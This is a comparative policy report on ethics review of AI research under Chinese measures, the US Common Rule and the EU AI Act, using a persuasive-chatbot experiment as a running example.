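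The other three matters are transparency, accountability and privacy. The team should disclose the system's purpose, logic and likely risks, keep logs so others can trace what happened at each stage, and protect personal data. These demands are sensible for a product close to release. They fit early research less well, since an experiment on why models improve with size may have no users who could intervene and no operating logic to explain. The measures give no weights for the six matters, so the committee would have to decide which to take seriously.

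The committee has 30 days from accepting the file to decide, and it can extend the deadline in complex cases. The Geopolitechs translation lists its options as approval, "approval after modification" and refusal. In the Chinese text reproduced by the Institute of Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the second option is *xiugai hou zaishen*, "review again after modification", which means a team must pass a second review after making the changes. The 2023 Measures allow both approval with modifications and a fresh review after them. The newer rule's list ends with "and so on" in Chinese, so a committee could perhaps still approve a project with modifications.

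A researcher who disagrees with a committee's decision has three working days to appeal to the same committee. If the committee finds the grounds sufficient, it must decide again within seven working days. Neither set of measures provides for an appeal to anybody else.

After approval, the project leader must report changes in the risks, and the committee normally checks the project again at least every 12 months. The committee can suspend or stop the work. Geopolitechs compares this continuing supervision to the regulation of medicines.

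Two or more committee members can review a project without a full meeting if its risks are no greater than those of daily life, if the team is making a minor change to an approved plan, or if a follow-up finds no major adjustments. If any reviewer objects or has doubts, the project goes to the full committee. This shorter procedure could spare universities a lot of paperwork if committees judge that most AI projects pose only everyday risks.

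In a public emergency, such as an epidemic, an ethics committee should generally finish its review within 72 hours. If the research also needs expert re-examination, the committee should finish its own review within 36 hours. The 2023 Measures forbid anyone to use an emergency as an excuse to avoid review or lower its standards.

Organisations working on a project together can recognise each other's reviews. If a partner is foreign, Article 12 of the 2023 Measures also requires the project to pass the ethics review prescribed in the partner's country. This adds little when that country doesn't require a review of the work.

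### Expert re-examination

Three kinds of AI research and development need a second review. An explanatory article in 中国电子报, an electronics industry newspaper, sets them out:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms, applications and systems able to mobilise public opinion and guide social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

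All three kinds of AI research were already on the list attached to the 2023 Measures, in almost the same words, along with four kinds of biological and medical research. Mandatory expert review of AI therefore began more than two years before 2026, when some commentators say it was introduced. The industry and science ministries can add or remove AI entries without rewriting the measures.

The project must pass its first review before the organisation can apply for re-examination. Central state-owned companies, and universities and institutes directly under central bodies, apply to the responsible ministry. Other organisations apply to the province. The ministry or province then appoints a panel. Under the 2023 Measures, the panel must include at least five respected specialists in the field, as well as experts in areas such as ethics and law. Members of the committee that first reviewed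 the project cannot take part.

The panel judges whether the committee followed the rules and whether its conclusion was reasonable. When judging reasonableness, it should consider "the actual situation of China's S&T development", which could favour a risky project in a field where China is trying to catch up. The panel can only approve or reject, by a vote of two-thirds of all its experts, and must return its opinion within 30 days.

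The committee then makes the final decision on the basis of that opinion. In theory it might disregard a rejection by the panel, but Article 47 of the 2023 Measures makes it punishable to carry out listed research that has not passed both reviews. The panel cannot overturn the committee's refusal of a project, because refused projects never reach it. Re-examination therefore gives the state another way to stop research but no way to force a university to approve it.

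Article 26 allows a project to skip re-examination if another form of government supervision already covers ethics. Such supervision includes registration, filing and approval under the rules for recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis (the Chinese term for deepfakes and similar media) and generative AI services. Many companies that offer these services to the public already have to file their algorithms with the internet regulator. According to SESEC, the exemption is meant to reduce administrative burdens.

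The exemption applies only to the second review, so the company's own committee or a service centre still has to examine the project. Article 26 does not specify who decides whether the other procedure covers ethics well enough. Geopolitechs adds that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm. None of the 37 articles contains this requirement, so if it exists, it comes from another rule.

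China's generative AI rules don't apply to systems that aren't offered to the public, so a university laboratory has nothing to file and cannot use the exemption from expert review. But a company preparing to release a similar system to millions of people may avoid the expert panel, though it must file with the internet regulator instead.

### The chatbot laboratory applies

A laboratory that trains a chatbot on social media posts and measures whether it changes users' political opinions would almost certainly need ethics review in China. The 2023 Measures cover tests and surveys of people, as well as research that uses personal information. The project falls under them on both grounds, because it tests users and draws on personal information in the posts, even if the posts are public. The 2026 AI Measures also apply if the project may pose a risk to public order, and a committee would find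 it hard to rule out that risk for a chatbot being tested for political persuasion.

The shorter procedure is unlikely to be available, because few people would call an experiment on political opinions an everyday risk. The university's committee must then decide whether the project belongs on the list for re-examination. That decision is difficult because it depends on whether the chatbot can move opinion, which is what the experiment is meant to test.

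The wording makes it harder to decide whether a study must go to the experts. The Chinese list describes systems able to mobilise public opinion *and* guide social consciousness, while CSET's translation of the corresponding 2023 item uses "or". A chatbot that shifts the views of a few hundred volunteers may do neither on a national scale, but a cautious committee would probably still send it to the experts, if only to share the responsibility.

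| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First review (Article 16) | University's ethics committee | 30 days after it accepts the file, with possible extension |
| Expert re-examination (Article 23) | Panel appointed by the ministry or province | 30 days after the application arrives |
| Final decision (Article 24) | University's ethics committee | No limit given |
| Registration (Article 44 of the 2023 Measures) | University | 30 days after approval |
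| Follow-up (Article 25) | University's ethics committee | Normally at least every six months |

If both bodies use all their time, the laboratory waits two months plus however long the committee needs for its final decision. If the committee demands changes, the repeat review could add another month. An appeal would take up to ten working days after the laboratory receives the decision, three to file it and seven for the committee to decide again. If the risks change significantly during the experiment, for example because the team switches to a much more persuasive model, the project has to go through both reviews again.

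Consent is likely to cause more trouble than the timetable. The newer measures don't list consent forms in the application file, but the 2023 Measures cover whatever the newer ones don't regulate, and they require a complete consent form and a full explanation of the risks for research on people. Users who know that a chatbot is trying to change their political views may resist it, which would make the measurement less accurate. Neither set of measures makes an exception for studies that must conceal their purpose until the end.

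To protect the people who wrote the posts, the committee would check compliance with China's privacy law, which allows reasonable use of information people have made public themselves. A committee might accept training a chatbot on the posts as reasonable use but still ask the laboratory to remove names, since Article 15 requires sufficient protection of private data.

### What is vague

The 2026 AI Measures cover research that "may pose ethical risks or challenges" to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Under the 2023 Measures, researchers first assess their own project, using a method their ethics committee has drawn up, and apply for review if it falls within the rules. A team that sees no risk in its work will not apply, and its committee may never hear of the project.

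Nobody has defined "public order" for this purpose. A broad reading could cover any program that recommends news or answers questions, while a narrow one could cover little more than tools for organising a riot. This vagueness gives officials a lot of discretion after the event, much as O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan found with Chinese requirements for AI products. A university can't easily tell in advance whether it is being too careful or not careful enough.

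The re-examination list also sets no threshold for a "strong" effect on emotions or a "high" degree of autonomy. SESEC points out that the categories resemble the EU's high-risk classes but are broader, and lead only to an additional review. Vagueness is less harmful here than in a ban, because a team that guesses wrong loses some weeks rather than the project.

Chinese experts differ on how to apply the rules. *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026) quotes Wei Yiming, chair of an expert committee on ethics for industry and information technology, as wanting to turn abstract principles into measurable technical indicators. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University argues for a system that accepts failure and tolerates prudent innovation. Indicators would make decisions more predictable, but a committee could satisfy them without thinking much about the project it is reviewing.

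### Registration and penalties

Organisations must register a new ethics committee on a national platform within 30 days, giving its members, charter and working rules. They must also register each approved project that is on the re-examination list, and report by 31 March each year on the committee's work and those projects. Ordinary AI projects don't have to be registered individually. The science ministry can therefore count the listed projects that have passed review, but its only information about other projects may be the annual reports.

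The 2023 Measures forbid forging documents, starting without approval, exceeding what the committee approved and obstructing a review. Committee members can also face penalties if they help falsify an application, abuse their power or neglect their duties. Institutions investigate violations by their own staff. If the institution or its head is under suspicion, the next higher authority investigates. For publicly funded projects, the body that manages the grant organises the investigation.

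Neither set of measures fixes a fine or a period of exclusion. Article 32 of the 2026 AI Measures refers instead to four existing laws, on cybersecurity, data security, personal information, and scientific progress. The last is the most relevant to a researcher who skips ethics review. It lets authorities stop a project that violates research ethics, recover public money and, in serious cases, bar the offender from publicly funded research for a time. Such a ban would have little effect on a company that pays for its own research. The personal information law allows much larger penalties, up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of a company's yearly turnover, but only for mishandling personal data, which a company that skips ethics review may not have done.

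### What institutions do in practice

Before the AI rules, most leading Chinese universities had no published requirement for ethics review outside medicine. *Ethical Governance in Chinese Universities*, a 2024 study by Dan Li, examined 42 comprehensive universities from the "Double First-Class" group, which the government singles out for support. Li searched the web for their ethics committees, then checked each university's and faculty's website. All 42 universities had a committee of some kind, but only 12 (28.6 percent) explicitly required review in non-medical disciplines.

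Web pages are an imperfect guide to what committees do, since a university may have internal rules it never posted or post rules that nobody follows. But Li also reports problems beyond missing pages. Committees had too few ethicists, lawyers, women and members of the public, and they lacked standard procedures, so similar projects could get different decisions. The non-medical committees dealt only with experiments on people and quantitative studies. Li also found no system for registering committees, which the 2023 Measures were meant to provide.

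Xia, Wang and Ge (2026), in *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设*, analysed a larger survey from the first months of those measures. The China National Center for Biotechnology Development collected questionnaires from 313 institutions between May and July 2024. The respondents ran ethics committees or the offices responsible for research ethics.

| Type of institution | Number surveyed | Had an ethics committee | Committees with fewer than seven members |
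|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and other medical institutions | 53 | 100% | None reported |
| Universities | 99 | 86.9% | 10 |
| Research institutes | 72 | 77.8% | 9 |
| Companies | 89 | 19.1% | 13 |

Only 17 of the 89 companies had a committee, and 13 of those committees were too small to comply with the 2023 Measures. The ethics rules that companies had mostly concerned human subjects and laboratory animals. More than three in ten companies had never held ethics training. However, 95.5 percent of all the institutions reported assessing the risks of their research, a figure based on managers' judgment of their own work.

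The survey went to institutions with state grants in biomedicine and population health, so it doesn't measure AI companies directly. Biomedical companies are probably more used to ethics review than software companies, so the figure for AI companies could be even lower. Large AI companies, however, have legal departments and deal often with regulators, and may do better than the small firms in such a sample. During the study's field research, some institutions also complained of inconsistent standards, opaque procedures and weak accountability for violations.

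More recent evidence consists mainly of rules, plans and tools. In April 2026 the University of Science and Technology of China's research institute in Suzhou issued a charter for its ethics committee. The charter requires prior review of research and teaching projects that raise AI ethics questions. The institute's leaders had approved it in January, before the 2026 AI Measures existed, and its legal basis is the 2023 Measures and earlier guidelines. So at least some universities had begun to extend ethics review to AI without waiting for a special rule.

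MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026) reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research arm of the industry ministry, is preparing a centre that will review AI projects and advise companies. Companies without their own ethics committee may soon be able to use it. Researchers are also trying to automate some of the review work. Fudan University's *Ethics Review Agent System "Mirror" 2.0 Debuts at WAIC 2026* (2026) announces the second version of an AI system for ethics review, developed jointly by philosophers and computer scientists. Such a tool might help a small committee handle its caseload, though somebody who understands both the ethics and the software would need to check it.

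There are no public figures on how many AI ethics committees are registered, or how many AI projects have been refused or sent for re-examination. There is also no publicly known penalty against an AI project under either set of measures. Authorities may have handled cases privately, and the newer rules have been in force for only eight months, but the expert list has applied to AI since December 2023.

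The industry ministry's pilot, which ran from 1 June to 30 November 2026, should eventually provide some numbers. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* lists its tasks. Each participating province was to nominate one or two cities to carry out practical assessments, build up committees and service centres, and help write technical standards. Provinces also had to complete at least three expert re-examinations. That is a low minimum for a province with many AI companies, and it suggests that officials thought they still had to learn how to do them.

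According to Beijing News, the ministry told a press conference on 26 August that several cities were carrying out AI ethics reviews, but gave no figures. No results were public by early December. When the cities report, they will have an incentive to describe their reviews as successful, because the ministry has promised the best performers publicity, favourable policies and funding.

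## Which AI research does American ethics review miss?

In China, the laboratory with the persuasive chatbot would probably have to pass two ethics reviews. In the United States, the same team could build the chatbot without any review and would need to contact an ethics committee only before testing it on people.

Some AI research can go without full ethics review because of the Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects. It requires such review by an institutional review board (IRB) only if a project has a link to the federal government, counts as research, has a human subject and does not qualify for an exemption.

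### The four questions

The rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or has chosen to regulate, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). A university that takes federal money for such research must promise in writing to comply. *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021) notes that nearly all American universities also apply the rule to their other research on human subjects, whoever funds it. Companies that fund their own research rarely have to follow the rule.

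American rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". This covers a team that labels a thousand posts to learn how sarcasm works, but not a company that labels the same posts to tidy up its own website. The definition also excludes journalism, oral history, criminal investigations and some operational work for defence and intelligence.

Some people argue that training or validating an algorithm isn't research either, because it produces a tool rather than knowledge. SACHRP, the committee that advised the health secretary on protecting research subjects, accepted this argument only for an algorithm that nobody will use beyond its original dataset. It compared other algorithms to new diagnostic tests and wanted the same oversight for both.

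A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information, for instance by talking to them or changing something in their surroundings. A person the researcher never meets also counts if the project uses their identifiable private information. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was recording them, or that nobody would publish what they had disclosed, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the researcher can readily find out whose it is.

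### Public and de-identified data

Much AI research has no human subject under this definition, because it uses data that is public, such as online posts, or not identifiable, such as medical records without names or other identifying details. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) notes that even a genome sequence doesn't count as readily identifiable once researchers have removed details such as the name and address.

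Research on private, identifiable data may still be exempt. The exemption in 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4) covers secondary research, in which a team reuses information that somebody collected for another purpose. The team doesn't need consent if it meets any one of four conditions:

- the information is publicly available;
- the researchers record it in a way that doesn't readily identify anyone, and they neither contact the people nor try to re-identify them;
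- federal health privacy rules already govern the use;
- the research is by or for a federal agency, which is reusing government data under federal privacy law.

Photographs from public websites qualify even if every face has a name under it.

Universities differ on how much a researcher must tell the institutional review board (IRB). Kaushik, Lipton and London argue in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (2023) that only an IRB can certify an exemption. But the regulation requires a board's involvement only for certain exemptions, which need a "limited IRB review" of matters such as privacy safeguards. UMBC, a Maryland university, requires no application for public datasets without identifiers (*Use of Publicly Available OR Identifiable Private Sources of Information*).

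Medical AI faces stricter review because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules. NIH's *Research Involving Super Intelligence*, guidance from the government's main funder of medical research, explains that the FDA does not distinguish between identifiable and de-identified data. (An executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage.) A team that trains a model on anonymous patient data to detect who might develop a disease therefore needs IRB review, even at the training stage, while a team that trains a model on anonymous posts to predict how people will vote does not.

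When an AI project that uses existing data does need review under the Common Rule, the review is likely to be light. SACHRP expected boards to find that most such projects pose minimal risk, which would allow an expedited review and usually a waiver of consent. In an expedited review, a single experienced board member can approve a project, but only the full board can refuse it.

### The clause on long-range effects

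A clause in 45 CFR 46.111, which lists the criteria for approval, keeps IRBs from weighing downstream harm. It excludes "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research," such as effects on public policy. The FDA's parallel rule contains the same clause, so although medical AI gets more review than other AI, that review also leaves out long-range effects.

SACHRP thought most boards would read the clause as preventing them from protecting groups against profiling or the reinforcement of existing bias. A board might argue that the harm from a model due for release next week is immediate, not "long-range". But deleting the clause would still not bring downstream harm into review, because the same paragraph has boards compare the expected benefits with "risks to subjects", and a voter whom someone else's chatbot later misleads is not a subject.

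Group harm was a problem before AI. SACHRP cites the case of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe whose members gave blood samples to researchers at Arizona State University. Many thought the samples were for diabetes research, but scientists also used them to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestral migrations. The migration research contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins. Removing the donors' names would not have prevented this harm, because the findings concerned the whole tribe.

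### The chatbot laboratory in two versions

The laboratory could run its project without recruiting anybody. It would train the chatbot on public posts, then score its arguments against old discussions in which people said what had changed their minds. Or it could test the chatbot on volunteers, as originally planned.

| Question | Existing posts only | Conversations with users |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a federal link? | If an agency funds it; otherwise university policy decides | If an agency funds it; otherwise university policy decides |
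| Is it research? | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a human subject? | Probably not | Yes |
| Is it exempt? | If the question arises, probably yes | Possibly, if the conversations are brief and harmless |
| Likely result | No review, or a quick confirmation | A confirmed exemption or IRB review |

A board might consider some posts private, for example because their writers expected only a few friends to read them. But the exemption for secondary research would still apply if the posts were publicly available. In its first text on AI, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps on its website, the advisory committee called this use of the exemption "particularly problematic". In the final version, three months later, the committee omitted that phrase but added that people might share less if they knew how researchers would use their posts.

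The volunteers in the other version are clearly human subjects, since their opinions are information about them. The laboratory could not use the exemption for surveys, because it also tries to change the answers, but it could apply for the one for "benign behavioral interventions", such as having people play an online game or solve puzzles in a noisy room. The volunteers must be adults who agree in advance, and the intervention must be brief, harmless and unlikely to have a significant lasting adverse effect. The laboratory must also either protect the volunteers' identities, show that disclosing their answers would not harm them, or undergo a limited IRB review.

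Ten minutes of conversation about a local tax might well qualify, but a month of daily conversations before an election probably would not. It is hard to say where the limit lies because nobody has settled whether a changed political opinion is an adverse effect.

Under this exemption, the team can hide the study's purpose from volunteers or mislead them about it only if they agree to this beforehand. China's measures make no such exception.

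If the project isn't exempt, the IRB would look at consent, privacy and possible harm to the volunteers. It could require the team to explain the experiment to them afterwards. It should not consider the risk that a political party will use the method on millions of voters. The laboratory could train the chatbot without approval, so it may have finished doing so by the time the board sees the application.

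### Crowdworkers

AI researchers often interact with people without regarding them as research subjects. They hire crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for a fee, to label texts, judge a model's answers or write examples for it to learn from. Shmueli and colleagues examined all 6,776 papers accepted at three leading language technology conferences from 2015 to 2020. They identified those that used crowdworkers and checked whether each mentioned payment or ethics review.

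Of 703 papers that used crowdworkers, 122 discussed payment and only 14, or 2 percent, mentioned approval or exemption by an IRB or similar body. The other 689 studies didn't necessarily break the rules. Some researchers may have obtained an exemption without reporting it, some worked outside the United States, and others may not have needed review.

Whether a study needs ethics review depends largely on the word "about" in the federal definition of a human subject, which covers people about whom researchers obtain information. A worker who marks the verbs in a sentence is providing information about the sentence, but asking the same worker to identify hate speech can reveal their political views. Kaushik and colleagues found that universities interpret the definition very differently, so the same study could need an application at one university and not at another. At Whittier College, interviews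 that focus on things or policies rather than people may fall outside the definition, while Loyola University counts nearly any interaction that yields published data.

Kaushik and colleagues also describe a loophole. One team can collect data from crowdworkers, replace their names with codes and publish the dataset without analysing the workers. Another team can then use the codes to study how the workers behave. Both projects may escape review, though a single team that did both would need it. Researchers have already done this kind of analysis, training models on such public datasets to predict which worker wrote a given text.

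The work can also be unpleasant. In one safety project, crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies so that researchers could train it to respond better. Kaushik and colleagues doubt that these workers legally counted as human subjects, although the dataset could reveal which of them were good at offensive language.

To close the loophole, they would extend the definition of a human subject so that it applies when researchers release data as well as when they analyse it. They would also have boards review a team's related studies together. But they oppose treating every crowdworker as a subject, arguing that a scientist who labels data for a colleague would then be one too. They would rather protect crowdworkers through employment law.

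### Private laboratories and state laws

The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly pay for their own research, so they usually lack the federal link that would require ethics review. Such a company can run the chatbot experiment on its own users without IRB approval, unless it takes federal money for the project, comes under FDA rules or has promised to comply. A company that publishes general findings about persuasion is plainly seeking generalizable knowledge, so Shmueli and colleagues go too far when they suggest that industry studies typically fall outside the legal definition of research.

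Research can escape ethics review even when a university partner is involved. A Cornell University professor helped design Facebook's 2014 emotion study and analyse its results. Cornell's IRB decided that no review was necessary because the professor had seen only results, not data about individual users.

The Common Rule leaves stricter state laws in force. Maryland extends the federal requirements to all research on human subjects in the state, whoever pays for it, but most states have no such general law.

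Newer state laws concern the most powerful AI models rather than research subjects. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and use enormous amounts of computing to train their models. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

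The California law affects research mainly because it covers models that a company uses internally. Developers must assess the catastrophic risks of such use and send summaries to the state. But no committee has to approve an experiment in advance, and a chatbot that shifts a few political opinions would fall far below the threshold for catastrophe.

### After the 2022 finding

In October 2022, SACHRP judged that much AI research complied with the rules without adequately protecting people. It urged the health secretary to rethink the line between public and private information and to re-examine what makes data identifiable. The Common Rule already required federal agencies to re-examine identifiability within a year of the revised rule and at least every four years after that, and the committee called this work overdue. The committee also wanted HHS to consider likely harm to groups when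 deciding whether to fund AI research.

The Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees IRBs, held a workshop on AI. The summary, OHRP (2024), lists the practical challenges of applying the Common Rule among the workshop's topics. After a later forum in Knoxville, the World Privacy Forum, a research group, wrote that nobody yet knew whether HHS would issue new guidance on AI.

The government then dismantled much of the system that might have produced such guidance. HHS terminated the advisory committee, effective 31 March 2025. According to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, the office shrank that spring to about 10 employees, compared with about 40 when fully staffed. Its director, Molly Klote, lost her job in July after six months.

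Klote had been adapting an online tool that the Department of Veterans Affairs had used for two years. It leads researchers through branching questions to determine whether a project is research and whether an exemption applies. She explains in *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) that the work stopped because "I was the branching logic." She had hoped to streamline the Common Rule and test which parts of it worked, and did not advocate heavier regulation.

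In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed as an open question whether the Common Rule adequately protects people when researchers reuse their identifiable data to develop AI. The next revision may loosen the rule. Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, reports that HHS has announced a forthcoming rule to reduce the burden on researchers. butterchurn and Adaptive Arachnid (2026), in *Do you trust the Trump regime to rewrite the ethical standards*, expect the new rule to let more studies bypass review. Both newsletters are openly hostile to the administration. It is unclear how the changes would affect AI research.

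### Stanford's review and conference statements

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review covers the downstream harm that IRBs do not consider. Teams applying for certain grants describe in a statement their project's risks to society, to groups within society and to the rest of the world, and explain how they will reduce those risks. Faculty from several disciplines read the statement and can ask for changes before the team receives its funding.

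Bernstein and colleagues evaluated the panel's first year, when it reviewed 41 proposals from an AI grant programme. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people, dual use, and whether datasets represented the population. All the researchers who answered a survey were willing to go through the process again, and 58 percent said it had influenced their project's design. Because so few responded, the margin of error on that figure runs from 37 to 77 percent. The survey also measured researchers' opinions of the review, not whether it prevented harm.

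Conferences reach more researchers, but later. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring statements on social impact in 2020 and moved the subject into a checklist the following year. In the ethics statement of *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021), a paper on collecting language data, the researchers say they expect their data to reinforce stereotypes, at least indirectly, and worry that their success could encourage others to hire crowdworkers for low pay. They also report that New York University's IRB considered this kind of work exempt from its oversight.

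### The case for a narrow remit

There are good reasons not to ask IRBs to predict the social effects of research. A board needs only five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. A board that mostly reviews medical studies and surveys has no special ability to predict how a language model will affect an election. It can invite experts to advise, but they often get such predictions wrong too.

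Wider review could also discourage legitimate research. If boards could weigh effects on public policy, they could refuse a study of minimum wages or policing because they disliked the policy its findings might support. The government, whose political appointees already screen research grants, might also pressure boards. Shmueli and colleagues cite critics who think bureaucratic review already hampers low-risk social science, and note that glaring ethical lapses have been rare since 1974. That record is only partly reassuring, because it reflects the kinds of harm the system was designed to detect.

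The argument about expertise is weaker than it looks. Boards already forecast the value of the knowledge a study may produce, and some misuse is easy to foresee. A separate 2026 federal policy covers dangerous research in the life sciences. Where an IRB lacks the necessary knowledge, a different panel could review the research. SACHRP thought the federal government was better placed than individual universities to deal with harms that spread far beyond one institution, and feared that local solutions would produce a patchwork of protections.

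The risk that review will restrict free inquiry is harder to dismiss, and it grows with the reviewers' power to reject proposals. Stanford's panel reduces this risk by mainly asking questions and requesting revisions, and it eventually supported all 41 proposals. But the panel could insist on answers because the researchers wanted a grant, and a company that pays for its own experiments would not have that reason to cooperate.

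## Which AI research do EU rules cover?

Four sets of rules can apply to the same AI project in the EU. The AI Act regulates AI systems and models, mainly once somebody releases or uses them. Data-protection law covers information about identifiable people, including when a team uses it to train a model. The EU has no single law like the US Common Rule or China's 2023 Measures that sets out which research projects need ethics review, so national law and university policy determine whether an ethics committee must approve the work. The European Commission also attaches ethics conditions to its research grants.

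Research undergoes ethics review only through the committees and the Commission's grant procedure. Under the AI Act and data-protection law, researchers must mostly judge for themselves whether they comply, and may hear from a regulator only if something goes wrong.

### Two exclusions in the AI Act

The AI Act's research exemption consists of two provisions. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models specifically developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and ...", along with their output. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on any AI system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. The July 2026 amendment left both provisions unchanged, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

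Placing a system on the market means supplying it on the EU market for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anybody pays. Putting it into service means supplying it for first use, either to the organisation that will use it or for the supplier's own use in the EU.

| | Article 2(6) | Article 2(8) |
|---|---|---|
| What it excludes | Systems, models and their output | Research, testing and development work |
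| May the work aim at a product? | No | Yes |
| When the exclusion ends | When the system serves another purpose | At release or first use |
| Does it cover real-world testing? | The text sets no limit | No |

Article 2(6) excludes from the Act a program that a university builds for its own astronomers to count galaxies, as long as they use it only for research. Article 2(8) excludes a company's work on developing software for marking school exams, but the product must comply with the rules in force on the day of release. If a sociologist uses a commercial chatbot to sort interviews, neither exclusion covers the chatbot, because its maker built it for general use.

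Neither article makes ethics review a condition of the exclusion. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Position*, a legal analysis for AI researchers, point out that only a recital, a non-binding paragraph in the Act's preamble, calls for research to follow recognised ethical standards. They add that the Act's rules would be a poor tool for filtering out dangerous research, because legislators wrote them for manufacturers. (The Act also excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes.)

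### Testing on real people

The research exemption in Article 2(8) of the AI Act does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An unreleased program for ranking job applicants can do little harm while its developers test it on invented CVs, but an applicant can miss out on a job once an employer tries it on real ones.

Article 60 sets conditions for such tests if the system is high-risk, a category that covers certain products and sensitive uses such as hiring, education, policing and elections. The developer submits a test plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved, unless national law rules that out. The developer normally also registers the test in an EU database. A test can last six months, and the developer can extend it once by another six after notifying the authority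 and explaining why.

Participants must give informed consent after learning the purpose, conditions and length of the test. They can leave at any time without giving a reason and ask the developer to delete their data. The developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions and decisions. Police tests can go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm the participants, and the police must delete the participants' data afterwards. Alternatively, a developer can test a system in a regulatory sandbox, a trial scheme that an authority supervises.

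Article 60(3) keeps in place any ethics review that EU or national law requires, so a developer may need approval from both an authority and an ethics committee.

These conditions may not apply to academic experiments. The limit on real-world testing appears only in Article 2(8), so a system that scientists build and use purely for research seems to remain outside the Act even when they test it on the public. The Act also defines real-world testing partly as checking whether a system meets the Act's requirements, and few scientists set out to check this. A company trying out a hiring tool can therefore face stricter rules under the Act than a university running a psychological experiment with a chatbot.

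### Joint projects with companies

The exclusions are harder to apply when a university and an employment agency build a CV-ranking program together. The university wants to study bias in hiring, and the agency hopes to sell the program.

On the strict reading, the project fails the "sole purpose" test because one partner wants a product. Wernick and Meding read the provision this way and warn that researchers can hardly foresee when a partnership will fail the test. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also favours a narrow reading, by analogy with EU chemicals law. That law distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research by purpose and scale. Scientific research must take place under controlled conditions and use less than a tonne of a substance a year, a limit with no obvious equivalent in AI research.

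The strict reading of "scientific research" fits the text of the AI Act better than the generous one, under which it shouldn't matter who funds the research or employs the scientists. The Act's recitals contrast scientific research with product-oriented research, and the legislators did not adopt the broader definition from EU data-protection law, which counts applied and privately funded research as scientific. Some commentators nevertheless accept that a corporate unit such as Google Health could sometimes qualify under the Act.

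Even if the CV project doesn't count as purely scientific, Article 2(8) exempts the work from the AI Act until the partners release the program, start using it or test it on real applicants.

### Publishing a model

AI researchers often upload their programs to public sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and leading conferences encourage this. Wernick and Meding argue that uploading a program can end the exclusion, because anyone in the EU can then download it, and it doesn't matter that it is free. They interpret "commercial activity" broadly enough to include professional work at a university. One of their reasons is that many high-risk systems serve public bodies, and the Act would not cover them if it applied only to businesses. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's examples of placing a general-purpose model on the market include uploading it to a public repository.

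On the opposite reading, a university that gives away a model is not acting commercially. The Commission's general guide to EU product law considers how regularly someone supplies goods and with what intentions, and does not count occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists as commercial. Supporters of this reading can also cite the freedom of science in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

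For a single upload by a university group, the second reading seems stronger. The Commission lists ways of supplying a model in the course of a commercial activity, so its list doesn't settle whether the activity is commercial. The Act would still cover public bodies if "commercial" kept its ordinary meaning, because it also applies when they put a system into service, commercially or not. The argument is weaker for a company that regularly publishes models to attract customers.

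An open-source licence often won't exempt an AI system from the Act. Article 2(12) exempts systems under such licences unless they are high-risk, fall under one of the Act's bans or have to meet its transparency rules. Wernick and Meding suggest that researchers could publish a bare model without an interface, since the high-risk duties apply to complete systems, or state that the model is for research only. They don't promise that either approach would work.

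The maximum fines are 15 million euros for breaking certain high-risk rules and 35 million for a banned practice. Wernick and Meding concede that regulators are unlikely to pursue universities first, and worry more that cautious university lawyers will advise against publishing. They estimate that the chance of the Act affecting research may be over 50 percent. They base this guess on experience with data-protection law and have no survey of researchers who held back a model.

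### Models that never leave the company

Some AI companies use a model themselves long before they release it, and may never release it. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-4 internally for six months before the public could try it.

*Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide by the law firm Weil, concludes that the Act generally doesn't apply to general-purpose models used purely internally, as long as they aren't essential for providing a product or service and don't affect individuals' rights. Weil bases this on the Act's preamble and the Commission's guidance.

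Pistillo argues that the Act covers most internal use. Under the Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, and the definition doesn't require outside customers. This wording applies to AI systems, while the Act covers general-purpose models only once somebody places them on the market. But Pistillo cites a passage in the Act's preamble under which a model counts as on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. This would bring in most internal models, because a model needs an interface and other software to be of much use, and employees rarely use one without them.

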